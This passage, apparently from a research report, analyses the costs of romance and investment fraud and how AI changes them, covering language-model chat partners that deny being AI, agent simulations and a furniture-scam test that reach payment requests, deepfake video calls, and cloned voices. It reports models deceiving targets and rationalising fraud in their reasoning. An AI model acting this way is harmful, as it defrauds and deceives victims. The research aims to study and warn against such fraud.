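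Older, normal-looking accounts are harder to get than new ones. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a wholesaler that sells new accounts, accounts with a verified identity and accounts with 1,000 followers as separate products. Gressel and colleagues' insiders mentioned identities at $70 to $100 each, hundreds of times the price of an American verification code. Scam workers can also build up accounts themselves. The software that Di Girolamo examined includes tools for "nurturing" accounts and for keeping a worker's contacts after a ban.

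The cost of contacting people depends mostly on how many an account reaches before the platform closes it. In the example with $2 conversations, the operation earned $42,100 from a million people, or 4.2 cents per person. If a $1.02 WhatsApp account reaches 50 people, each contact costs 2 cents and about half of the profit disappears. If it reaches only 20, each contact costs 5.1 cents and the operation loses money. An account built on a $70 identity would have to reach almost 1,700 people to break even.

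Free conversation would not remove this limit. If one person in 10,000 will pay $2,000, the average person contacted is worth at most 20 cents, even if the scammer finds every victim and wastes nothing on anyone else. Real operations may earn more per target, since many romance-baiting victims pay far more than $2,000. But a worker who brings in about $10,000 a month from 50,000 targets also earns 20 cents per target. This is only a rough check, because it combines Koorimannil's volume with an average for other workers, but it suggests that the invented figures are not wildly off.

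Platforms remove accounts in bulk. Meta took down 2,000 Facebook accounts that scammers in Myanmar were using, according to PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams*. Over four days in May 2026, a US government task force worked with Meta, Google and other companies to disrupt more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts linked to Southeast Asian scam networks, according to the Altoona Mirror's *US tech powers global scam industry*.

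At $0.10 to $1.02 each, verification codes for 1.4 million new accounts would cost between $140,000 and $1.4 million, a tiny sum for an industry that takes in billions. But the new accounts would have no history or friends, and platforms could close them sooner. A mass closure of accounts would interrupt fewer of the conversations close to a payment, because by then workers have usually moved the target to an encrypted app.

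## Keeping up the conversation with language models

Once a target has moved to an encrypted app, fraudsters begin the long work of building trust. In the Myanmar division, 87% of the staff worked on contacting targets and building their trust. A language model can take over that work only if it can keep up a relationship for days without the target noticing that it is a model, and a fraud group has reason to use one only if it costs less than a worker or brings in more money.

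### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the work. They recruited 36 volunteers, mainly through the lead author's university, and put four in a pilot and the other 32 in the main trial. Ten of them dropped out of the main trial because they lacked time or interest, leaving 22 people from 12 countries, most with a university degree.

For seven days, each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, but not that one partner was a language model. Both partners followed a plan based on scam manuals and victims' chats. They began with light topics, moved on to personal ones, and made a request on the last day. The conversations stayed platonic.

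The human partners worked at the same university and had six hours of training. The AI partner ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Software around the models kept summaries of earlier days, paced the replies and restarted lapsed conversations. The researchers instructed the model to deny being an AI.

At the end, participants rated each partner from 1 to 5 on a series of statements. The researchers grouped these into four scales and averaged them into an overall score. The model scored higher on every scale, but some of the gaps could easily be due to chance.

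| Scale | What the statements cover | Gap in the model's favor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | The partner listens and would not abuse a confidence | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Chatting makes the participant feel happier and less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | The partner would keep promises and turn up to a meeting | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | The participant feels safe sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
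| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The gap is the average difference between each participant's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The paper labels it *r*, but the numbers fit this definition. If the differences follow a bell curve, an overall gap of 0.64 means about three in four participants trusted the model more than the person. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if people trusted both kinds of partner equally.

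The differences in reliableness and online trust miss the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Testing four scales also makes it more likely that at least one difference arises by chance. The simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which only emotional trust meets. The model's clearest lead is therefore in making people feel heard. Its lead in reliableness, which is probably closer to what a fraudster needs when money comes up, is uncertain.

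In the trial, participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, more than twice as many as to the person. One participant called the model's company "almost addictive". This was despite the human partners probably having more time for each person than a scam compound worker does. The trial asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, while a worker with 100 chats in a 16-hour shift has less than ten minutes for each.

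On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The model persuaded 10 participants (46%), and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%).

Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value. Everyone received both requests, so the comparison depends on the people who agreed to one and refused the other. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's, then six people agreed only to the model's and none only to the human's, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If just one of the four refused the model, the split is seven to one and the p-value rises to 0.07. If all four refused it, the split is ten to four and the p-value is 0.18. The result is consistent with the trust scores, but 22 people are too few to show how large the model's advantage is.

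### How far the trial's result carries over

The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity app. The model had been preparing for this request since day five, when its persona mentioned helping a friend improve the app. Some of the ten may have agreed because the app was more useful or the story was better, regardless of who told it.

The study setting made it easier for both the model and the human partners to gain participants' trust. Both were introduced as part of the study team, so participants had a university's word that they were safe. Participants had also agreed to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Even so, nearly a third of those enrolled lost interest or ran out of time, although they had volunteered and would receive a small payment for finishing. Installing a free app is also far less risky than sending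 someone one's savings. None of this explains why the model did better than the human partners, but it means that neither 46% nor 18% is a forecast of how real targets would behave.

Real scam workers might do better than the human partners did. Gressel and colleagues point out that university staff lack months of practice at manipulation and the desperation of people who face violence if they fail. But a worker who hates the job and is handling many chats at once may be less engaging than a relaxed university staff member.

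Gressel and colleagues think their participants were harder to fool than typical victims, since they probably knew more about technology. Some suspected the model, usually because it seemed to know too much, but nearly all accepted its explanations. When it forgot one participant's name, it blamed a bad memory and was believed. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but participants may have noticed the signs earlier and had no reason to connect them. If so, a simple warning that a new online friend might be software could help people more than the trial suggests.

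The trial lasted seven days, but this kind of fraud often takes months, so the trial can't show whether a model would keep its story consistent for that long. But the model's task ends when a closer takes over, and Koorimannil's bosses gave him only four days to reach that point. The developers of both models in the trial have since released several newer generations. The trial is best read as evidence that a model available in early 2025 could already hold a stranger's interest for a week.

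### A complete fraud in simulation

Francis, Bright and Gallacher's *Cheap Date?* (2026) tested whether AI agents, which are models that can operate websites and other software themselves, could carry out a romance fraud from first contact to a request for money. The researchers built an artificial internet with a dating site, a social network and webmail, and filled it with invented people. An agent succeeded if it emailed the target to request a bank transfer and included payment details.

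Francis and colleagues tried 19 models ten times each. Of the 190 runs, 21 (11%) succeeded, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). All 21 used open-weight models of moderate size. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them outside the developer's control. The most advanced closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's service, generally stopped earlier, which Francis and colleagues attribute to their safeguards. Very small models failed less because they refused than because they could not complete the whole sequence of steps. Since each model had ten attempts, at least three models must have succeeded.

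The researchers had programmed the invented people to comply, so the 11% measures how often an agent was willing and able to carry out the steps, not how often a real person would pay. Real targets hesitate and ask awkward questions, which would lower the success rate. But the researchers used one setup for all the models and made no attempt to get around refusals or adjust the instructions for each model. A criminal group would drop the models that failed and keep improving the setup for the best one, which would raise the rate.

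The closed models' record looks weaker in *I Do Intend to Deliver*. Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure instructed ten models to offer free patio furniture for a $70 delivery fee, paid in advance, without using the word "scam". The same model played the buyer in each conversation, so the results show which models complied but not how real buyers would behave.

The buyer paid in 544 of 720 conversations (76%) run by open-weight models and in 193 of 480 (40%) run by closed ones. The closed models differed enormously:

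| Closed model | Developer | Conversations in which the buyer paid, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | OpenAI | 90 |

Grok refused every time. Opus seldom refused, but in 88 conversations it agreed to payment on delivery, which removed the fraud. Sonnet and GPT agreed to this almost only with the most suspicious of the four kinds of buyer that Squire tested. Across all the models, the seller identified a likely scam in its reasoning or messages in 472 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. The reasoning in those cases tended to be about whether the seller was honest, with lines such as "I do intend to deliver", though no furniture existed.

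The two experiments probably had different results because one task looks more like fraud than the other. A delivery fee is an ordinary request, and a conversation about it lasts three or four turns. A fake identity, a courtship and a bank transfer together are much easier to recognize as fraud. The trust stage alone is harder to recognize because it consists of friendly conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept that up for a week in the trial, and standard safety filters missed nearly all such chats in a separate test. In a compound, a human closer takes over before anyone asks for money, so a closed model that would refuse to request a transfer may never be told to request one.

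### What a success costs

The successful runs in *Cheap Date?* cost about $0.20 each in model fees. The average for all runs was about $0.30, according to EconoTimes. At that price, 190 runs cost $57, or about $2.70 for each of the 21 successes, which is more than 13 times the cost of a successful run alone.

The cost per success is the cost per run divided by the share of runs that succeed, so a fraud group's cost depends on how well it chooses its model. The $2.70 figure assumes the group keeps using all 19 models equally, including closed models that never finished, but a group would soon stop paying for those. If the 21 successes came from just three models, these succeeded in 70% of their 30 runs, and at $0.20 a run each success would cost about $0.29. If the successes came from seven models, the rate would be 30% and the cost about $0.67. The minimum is $0.20, which assumes every run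 succeeds.

Francis and colleagues compare the model's cost with a budget for human labor in scam centers and conclude that moderately sized open-weight models cut the cost of a scam by more than 90%. For that to hold, the human version must cost more than $2 per success if the model's cost is $0.20, which excludes failures, or more than $27 if it is $2.70, which includes them.

Running the model would also cost more in a real fraud. The simulated targets gave in without a long courtship, while Donnie and Jean Booth exchanged 10,449 messages in 237 days. Francis and colleagues say they still want to test longer interactions, less willing targets and account bans.

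### A worker and a model, message by message

A fairer comparison is the cost of a single message, because workers and models both produce messages and a conversation can be any length.

Booth's exchange averaged 44 messages a day. If half came from the fraudster, he wrote 22 a day, or 660 a month. If a compound worker sends 1,000 messages a day, about one a minute over a 16-hour shift, every day of the month, that worker could keep up 45 conversations like Booth's at once. At $400 a month, the same as the dating-site supervisor, each message would cost 1.3 cents.

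Developers charge for both the text a model reads and the text it writes, priced by the token, which is a word or part of one. Before each reply, a model playing a persona has to read its instructions, a summary of earlier days and the latest messages. If these come to 3,000 tokens at $3 per million, roughly the price of a leading model in early 2025, reading them costs 0.9 cents. The short reply brings the total to about 1 cent.

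A cheaper model changes this considerably. In Squire's experiment, four open-weight models each cost less than half a cent per payment obtained, while Opus cost about 13 cents, partly because it obtained few payments. Per conversation, Opus cost about 2.7 cents and the open-weight models at most 0.43 cents, making them at least six times cheaper. The last row of the table assumes a tenth of the 2025 price.

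| Who writes the messages | Cost per month | Cost per message | Month-long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who gets little more than food | $200 | 0.67 cents | $4.40 |
| Worker paid like the dating-site supervisor | $400 | 1.3 cents | $8.80 |
| The same, plus food, guards and recruiters | $1,200 | 4 cents | $26.40 |
| Leading model at an early 2025 price | – | 1 cent | $6.60 |
| Open-weight model at a tenth of that price | – | 0.1 cents | $0.66 |

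The $200 in the first row is $111 a month for recruitment plus $89 for food and everything else. That worker costs less than the leading model, while the other two cost more. The cheap model costs less than all three workers, by 85%, 92% and 97%.

These inputs are guesses, but they show that two seemingly contradictory claims can both be true. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labor cost less than paid access to models, which is consistent with the first and fourth rows. Francis and colleagues found that a model saves more than 90%, which is consistent with the last row if a worker costs a compound $400 or more.

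### Why the insiders preferred people

Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025, at least a year before Francis and colleagues published their simulation in December 2026. In between, models that anyone can download became good enough to carry a simulated fraud through to the request for money. What the insiders said was probably true of the models they had in mind, but it has become less true since. By September 2026, over 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people on fake dating apps, according to an Anthropic report covered in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*.

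Gressel and colleagues report no prices behind the insiders' claim, so it is hard to know exactly what the insiders were comparing. Many of their workers already pasted chats into an ordinary ChatGPT account and sent back what it drafted, so the choice was probably not between a worker and a model. Such an account is free or has a flat monthly fee, while a fully automated system normally uses developer access, which charges for every token. In early 2025, automation would have meant replacing a cheap worker and a nearly free assistant with a system that charged a cent a message.

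An assistant of this kind also lowers the labor cost of each message. According to the Associated Press, Koorimannil used software built on AI models, and he told the agency that "everyone is a robot there". If he sent 22 messages to each of the 100 people he chatted with in a shift, he sent 2,200 in 16 hours, or one every 26 seconds. That is too fast for someone composing replies in a foreign language but possible for someone approving drafts. At that pace, labor costs 0.6 cents per message instead of 1.3 for a worker who costs $400 a month, and 0.3 cents for one who costs $200. Many of his 100 chats were probably much shorter than Booth's, so he may have sent fewer messages. Still, once a model drafts the replies, removing the worker saves less than the table suggests.

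Compounds can also recover money from workers, which they can't do from software. One survivor interviewed by Gressel and colleagues was released from Myanmar after their family paid $40,000. Spread over an 18-month contract, that is about $2,200 a month, more than any worker in the table costs. Few families can pay that much, but even the $3,000 release payment another survivor described to the UN comes to $167 a month, which nearly offsets the $200 in the first row. A manager who counts this income might believe that trafficked workers cost nothing.

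Including supervision reduces the saving from using the cheap model only from 92% to 84%. A model needs someone to catch its mistakes, such as introducing itself twice to the same person. If a $400 worker checks one message in ten and spends as long on each check as on writing a message, that adds 0.13 cents per message, more than the cheap model itself costs. Human workers need supervision too. One insider described teams of 12, and others said that team leaders watched the workers, answered their questions and reported those who misbehaved. A leader who costs $400 adds 0.11 cents per message. With supervision included, the cheap model costs 0.23 cents per message and the worker 1.4 cents.

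Building an automated system costs money before it saves any. If its developers cost $10,000 a month and it saves 1.2 cents per message, it has to replace about 27 workers to cover that expense. A division with 260 people writing to targets could manage this easily, and some of Gressel and colleagues' insiders described syndicates with their own software teams. Small crews may have the most to gain from cheap conversation, but they will probably have to buy a finished product or use consumer accounts, because a crew of three could not recover the development cost.

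### What the saving is worth

Romance-baiting operations could gain much more from a model that wins over more targets than from saving on wages, which come to at most about 12% of what a worker brings in. In the trial, the model persuaded two and a half times as many people as the human partners did. That ratio is unlikely to hold when targets are asked for their savings, and closers would still have to get the money. But if only a tenth of the improvement carried over, a worker's targets would bring in 15% more. On a monthly take of $10,000, that is $1,500, which exceeds the entire cost of the worker.

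If one in 100 month-long conversations ends in a payment, the $400 worker's conversations cost $880 per victim and the cheap model's cost $66. The fraud is profitable either way when a victim loses $12,000, as the Michigan man did, but conversation costs matter much more when each victim pays little.

The furniture fraud takes in $70 at a time. A four-message conversation costs 5.3 cents with the $400 worker and 0.4 cents with the cheap model, close to the maximum of 0.43 cents for the four open-weight models in Squire's experiment. The worker's version breaks even if about one person in 1,300 pays, and the model's version if one in 17,500 does. Both versions also need accounts to post from and somewhere to receive the money, which would probably cost more than the model.

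## How synthetic faces and voices pass a victim's checks

After weeks of messages, a victim may want to see or hear the person on the other end. Not everyone insists on this. Jean Booth, for example, sent more than $90,000 to someone she had never spoken to. When a victim did insist, the group used to need someone who looked like the persona's photographs and could talk like the persona.

The value of passing a video-call check depends on how many victims a group would otherwise lose. As an invented example, suppose 30% of the people who are about to pay insist on a video call, and half of them leave if they don't get one. A group that can't take the call loses 15% of its victims, so learning to take it would bring in about 18% more money, which is more than the group's whole wage bill.

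### Photographs, faces and voices

Scammers have long used photographs of real people, which are free but can be traced to the person pictured. Some of the people who fell for Hunter's stolen photographs later went looking for him, according to FRONTLINE. A generated photograph shows a person who doesn't exist, so it can't be traced to a real person. Real pictures are still useful, and scammers sell each other sets of them to make it look as if a persona has been on holiday in Paris or has bought a house in Los Angeles, according to *She ‘wants to die there.’*, a 2025 CNN investigation by Rebane and Montgomery.

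Face-swap software tracks the face in a live video and redraws it as someone else's, with the same movements and expressions. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public photograph and a consumer graphics card are now enough. If a suitable computer costs $2,000 and lasts two years, it works out to about $83 a month, less than even the cheapest worker costs.

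Live face swaps still fail in recognizable ways. The picture may flicker, the edge of the face may look wrong, and the likeness may weaken when the head turns far to one side or something passes in front of the face. A swap is also likely to fail if the person on camera differs from the imitated person in sex or ethnic group.

Firc and colleagues measured some of these weaknesses in 36 genuine and 72 face-swapped live sessions with six volunteers. They scored the videos with detection software that had not been trained on the two face-swapping programs. If the software compared a random swapped session with a random genuine one, it would rate the swapped one as more suspicious 88% of the time when people sat still and 99% of the time when they moved as instructed.

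One popular test, covering part of the face with a hand, did badly. The software was worse at catching one of the two programs when the volunteers did this than when they sat still (84% against 91%). That program has a feature that keeps a hand in front of the face looking natural, which may explain the result. Six volunteers are too few to rank the tests, but a trick that exposed face swaps a few years ago may not work now. A victim looking at a phone will also probably notice less than the software did.

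A voice clone applies the characteristics of a recorded voice to typed text or another person's speech. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) made clones from recordings that averaged about 12 seconds. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio gave an "85% voice match", but a match score doesn't measure how many listeners would be fooled.

A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it imitates. This hardly matters when the scammer poses as an invented lover, because the victim has no real voice to compare it with. Any pleasant voice will do if it stays the same across calls.

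### The people on camera

Scam compounds first handled victims' requests for video calls by hiring people, known in the trade as models. Susan, a former scam worker who posed as a rich young woman from Brooklyn, said in UN News' *Southeast Asia* that her compound had models for these calls.

Sara, a South African trafficked to a compound in Myanmar in 2022, worked there as a model, playing the scammers' personas on video calls. She told Rebane and Montgomery that the scammers called her in when a victim was ready to invest a large sum. She read the chat history at short notice, then joined the call using a face filter. Her company had a handful of models for several hundred scammers.

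Some of the characters Sara played were Asian women, which is hard to reconcile with Firc and colleagues' point about ethnic group unless she resembled the characters. Victims who had been in love for weeks may also have overlooked faults that a researcher would spot at once.

Models hired for video calls can earn up to $6,000 a month, 15 times as much as the dating-site supervisor. Face swaps let a group hire fewer of them, because one model can play many personas. Suppose a company has 300 workers who each need one call a week, and each call takes 45 minutes, including the time to read the chat. Three models working 80 hours a week can cover the 225 hours of calls. If the workers use 20 different faces and the company doesn't use face swaps, it has to hire 20 models, who are each on calls for only about 11 hours a week.

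| | Models needed | Monthly pay at $6,000 each | Per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for each face | 20 | $120,000 | $400 |
| Any model can play any face | 3 | $18,000 | $60 |

Sara described something close to three models for 300 workers. Even the more expensive arrangement would take up only 4% of the $10,000 a worker brings in, so the cost of hiring models probably never limited large compounds much. Finding 20 people who look right, speak good English and will do the work may have been harder than paying them.

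A company could also manage with three models by building all its profiles around their real faces, but real faces get recognized. In *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job*, the fraud specialist behind the blog Frank on Fraud describes scrolling through video advertisements by people seeking this kind of work and recognizing a woman whom scammers had used two months earlier to try to defraud his mother.

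At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI mentioned synthetic media, typically a brief face-swapped call to "verify" the persona. Groups still hire people to show their real faces. Rebane and Montgomery quote an applicant who listed a year as an "AI model" for American targets and separate experience as a "real face model" for European ones. Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* describes an agency whose models also offer to pass identity checks and meet victims in person.

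Face swaps make a human model's looks less important, but she still has to speak the language, remember earlier chats and act the part. A model's contract that Rebane and Montgomery saw required her to understand the customer's chat history, handle difficult questions and adjust her emotions to suit. She also had to study golf, luxury cars and how wealthy people live.

Small crews may gain more from synthetic faces and voices than scam compounds do, because compounds can employ models to take video calls. A crew of three can't keep a model on the payroll, and a man posing as a woman previously couldn't take the call himself. With software that changes both his face and his voice, he may get through a short call if the victim doesn't look too closely.

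### How well people spot the fakes

Researchers have tested whether people can tell synthetic photographs, videos and voices from real ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed volunteers a mix of real portraits and portraits made by OpenAI's and Google's image generators in July 2025. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran a similar web quiz with images chosen to be difficult. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) covers videos. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played people the opening seconds of invented scam calls, half read by humans and half by synthetic voices.

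| Study | What people judged | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 1,664 | 85% |
| Pavão | Difficult images | 165 | 54% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Videos | 195 | 76% |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Scam-call openings | 22 | 37.5% |

Guessing would get about 50% right in most of these tests. It may do better in Kim and Kim's, because two-thirds of their image pool was synthetic. Someone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67% if the test images had the same mix as the pool.

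The gap between 85% and 54% probably comes mostly from how the researchers chose the images. A scammer who generates 100 portraits and posts the most convincing one is selecting images as Pavão did, so 54% is the better guide to a carefully made profile.

Accuracy also fell with age. Among people using phones, Kim and Kim found that it dropped by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, so a typical 60-year-old scored about 18 points lower than a typical 30-year-old. On computers, the difference was about 7 points.

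Bhatti and colleagues' participants were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They judged by pauses, filler words and emotion, which used to be signs of a human speaker. But the researchers had scripted the same "ums" and hesitations for both kinds of voice, so the human speakers were reading theirs aloud too. A scam worker reading from a script may sound just as artificial. The test used only two synthetic voices and two human ones, so the result may reflect those four voices more than synthetic speech in general. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports accuracy between 60% and 80% in many other experiments, and far lower in a few.

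All these participants knew that some of what they saw or heard was fake. Victims usually get no such warning, so they will probably notice less. In the video experiment, people caught 72% of the fakes but also called 21% of the real videos fake, and they were equally confident about both kinds of video. If one video call in 100 were fake, someone with that record would wrongly suspect about 29 genuine callers for every fake they caught, and few people would stay that suspicious for long.

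A scammer who imitates a particular person needs the victim to recognize that person's voice. Tang and Groh asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker, using the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged that a clone and a real recording of the same speaker were the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings made on different occasions. They also mistook two different people for the same speaker in 26% of pairs of real recordings. The clones were slightly less convincing than the real voices.

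Listeners in a study by Barrington and colleagues (2025) mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

In about 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener didn't identify the speaker. People recognize familiar voices much better than they compare unfamiliar ones, so a mother should be harder to fool than these volunteers. But she may hear only a few seconds of crying over a bad line, and she will expect her child to sound strange.

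### Impersonating someone the victim knows of

In a fake family emergency, the scammer needs a recording of one relative's voice and the phone number of another family member. Knowing that the first relative can't be reached at that moment also helps. A short clip from social media can provide the voice, but finding the family connection is harder because the scammer has to work it out again for each victim. Language models may reduce this work if they can identify family members from public posts, which they already use to tailor emails.

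Hard evidence on these cases is limited. Trend Micro's *Reimagining Fraud Operations* and Maimon both describe fake kidnapping videos, but neither indicates how much money they bring in. Calls that seem to come from a frightened relative are also hard to verify afterwards. Without a recording, the victim can't show whether the voice was a clone, an actor or a stranger they mistook for the relative in their panic.

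Celebrity impersonators need to know almost nothing about the victim in advance. Photographs and footage of famous people are plentiful, and fans already have a reason to answer. *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026), an AFP story published by the South China Morning Post, describes a Filipino domestic worker, Maria, who met a man on a dating site. He claimed to be Prince Hamdan, the crown prince of Dubai, and appeared as the prince on live video calls.

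AI use is well established in this case because AFP saw a recording of one call. The prince's face flickered, and the voice matched the lips but was not the prince's. Maria believed in him anyway. The man wrote to her constantly, even while she slept, and she felt there was "a love spell" between them. A better voice clone would have added little. Daily attention was the scarce input, and a language model can now supply it cheaply.

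Impersonating an executive depends much more on knowledge of the company, because the scammer has to find out who can approve a payment, whose orders that person follows and what sort of transfer would look normal. In the best-known case, from 2024, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Firc and colleagues took the case from CNN's report and did not examine the call themselves.

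*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* reports that an energy company lost €220,000 in 2019 to someone who imitated its chief executive's voice. The paper treats this as voice cloning, but a good mimic could have done the same over the phone.

These losses are big enough to pay for a lot of research on a single target. If a group spent $10,000 per company learning how it approves payments, it could fail 21 times, succeed once and still make money on €220,000. Cheaper voice synthesis would barely change that calculation. Synthesis matters more because it lets the group attempt the call at all, since few criminals sound like a particular chief executive.

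Official impersonation needs the least synthesis of the four, because hardly anyone knows what the officer or bank employee is supposed to sound like. Casie, a Filipina whom traffickers took to Cambodia, told Rebane and Montgomery about the script she had to read. She gave her own first name, said she was calling from the phone company Verizon, asked for "Mr. John" and told him that his SIM card was involved in money laundering. She needed to know only a name and a phone number. She didn't have to sound like any particular person, so software could only have made the call in her place.

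### Calls without a human caller

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a voice connection and a web browser and instructed it to carry out five frauds, such as taking over an email account or posing as the tax office to collect gift cards. They tried each fraud five times, and nine of the 25 attempts (36%) succeeded. The agent got into the email account in three of five attempts but completed a bank transfer, which took 26 steps and about three minutes, in only one.

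The 36% success rate measures how often the agent completed the steps. The researchers played the victims and gave up their passwords when asked, so they did not test whether the agent could persuade anyone. Many failures happened because the model misheard a username or password. The voice models of 2026 are several generations newer, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Researchers have since studied persuasion as well. Bhatti and colleagues cite experiments with an automated phone system called ViKing, which got people to reveal sensitive information at "substantial rates". Their own experiment suggests that a synthetic voice alone would not give the caller away, though it used recordings rather than live calls. Gressel and colleagues' week-long trial was limited to text. In a full test, an automated caller would have to try to take real money from people who didn't know they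 were in an experiment, which no ethics board would approve.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime expects criminal groups to start using AI agents to find victims and run these conversations more independently, McPherson reported for Reuters in July 2026. Cost will affect how soon this happens, if it does.

In the 2024 test, a successful tax-office call made by software took 86 seconds and cost $0.17. A compound worker who costs $400 a month and works 16 hours a day, or about $0.83 an hour, could make the same call for 2 cents, about an eighth as much. If software prices have fallen tenfold since then, the two now cost about the same. A small crew that pays a caller $15 an hour spends 36 cents on the same call, so software was already cheaper for them in 2024.

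## Collecting and moving the money

After a victim has seen the persona on video, the group still has to get her to pay and then turn the payment into money it can spend.

### From trust to the first payment

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one scammer brought up money. The researchers used a language model, with people checking its messages, to pose as Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer. The scammer, posing as a Ukrainian beautician, greeted Jason on the social network Truth Social and after five days asked to move to another messenger. The scammer introduced Bitcoin by mentioning a magazine article, offered to teach Jason to invest, and later asked about his account at Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange. Jason said he had a bit over $300. On day 12 the scammer pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official app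 store. Jason never did, and the researchers ended the conversation after 28 days.

The scammer never asked Jason for money. Spokoyny and colleagues note that scammers often tempt a victim into asking whether he can invest too. In older-style romance fraud, the offender does ask for money. Maimon found that the first request is usually small, such as phone credit, to test whether the target will send anything. Fraudsters then claim bigger emergencies, and some invent a lawyer, doctor or bank official to back up the story.

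In romance baiting, a closer normally takes over at about this point and often lets the victim withdraw a little money after her first deposit. Exchanges could have spotted many of these payouts. Griffin and Mei found that 78% of the small payments that looked like early withdrawals came from cryptocurrency addresses with more than ten transactions, so the scammers evidently saw little need to hide the payments.

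Larger deposits and invented fees follow, as in A.H.'s case. After the platform disappears, some victims also pay a fake law firm or official who promises to recover their money. IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses were $1.4 billion, which may include money lost in the original fraud.

### Why groups keep human closers

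Insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study consistently described the extraction stage as too important to leave to software. It is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. A closer has to improvise, read the victim's mood and answer doubts as they come up. Senior staff also run the fake platform and the laundering. The researchers expect people to keep handling this stage even if software takes over the other two.

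The wasted weeks are the weaker part of this argument because, by the earlier estimate, even a human worker's conversations cost less than $1,000 per paying victim, while the payment may be worth $100,000.

Closers' wages are small by comparison too. At $10,000 each, the Myanmar division's 260 front-line workers would bring in $2.6 million a month. Suppose 15 of the other 40 staff are closers who earn $6,000 each, the top rate for video-call models. Together they would cost $90,000 a month, about 3.5% of the takings. If software that cost nothing replaced them but brought in 4% less, the group would be worse off. Software that brought in 10% more would add $260,000 a month, almost three times the closers' pay. A group therefore has reason to choose whichever is more persuasive, almost regardless of cost.

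Nobody has shown that a model is more persuasive at the collection stage. The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' trial risked nothing by installing an app, and the simulated targets in *Cheap Date?* always complied.

Squire's furniture experiment included suspicious buyers, and two of the closed models tended to give up on getting the advance payment from the most suspicious ones. This may be due more to the models' safeguards than to a lack of skill, and a fraud group could use an open-weight model instead.

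Jason is better evidence that a model can improvise. The model invented an account balance, stalled over the app and held the scammer's interest four times as long as the trial lasted. But people were supervising it, and a scammer hoping to be paid has a reason to overlook oddities. None of these experiments shows whether a model can talk a worried person into sending their savings, so the insiders' caution still seems reasonable for large payments. It makes less sense for a $70 delivery fee, where losing a sale costs little and hiring a person to close it would cost too much.

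### How victims pay

Victims of investment fraud made 72% of their reported payments in cryptocurrency and 19% by wire or other bank transfer, according to the FBI. The most common method accounted for only 31% of payments in romance fraud and 28% in extortion.

The next table measures cryptocurrency's role by money lost instead of by number of payments.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency | Share |
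|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $7.28 billion | 84% |
| Tech support | $2.13 billion | $1.23 billion | 57% |
| Extortion | $122 million | $63 million | 52% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $395 million | 42% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $281 million | 35% |

IC3 applies the cryptocurrency label to any complaint that mentions it, so these shares probably overstate how much victims paid that way. Romance victims who mentioned cryptocurrency lost about $67,000 on average, compared with $31,000 for those who did not. Cryptocurrency may make large payments easier, and offenders may also steer their richest victims towards it.

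A victim without an exchange account can put cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk, a machine like an ATM that sends the money to an address the scammer supplies. In 2025, 13,460 complaints involved kiosks, with losses of $389 million. People aged 60 and over lost about two-thirds of that. The FBI (2026) cautions in a separate notice that these complaints may also include other kinds of payment.

### From payment to cash

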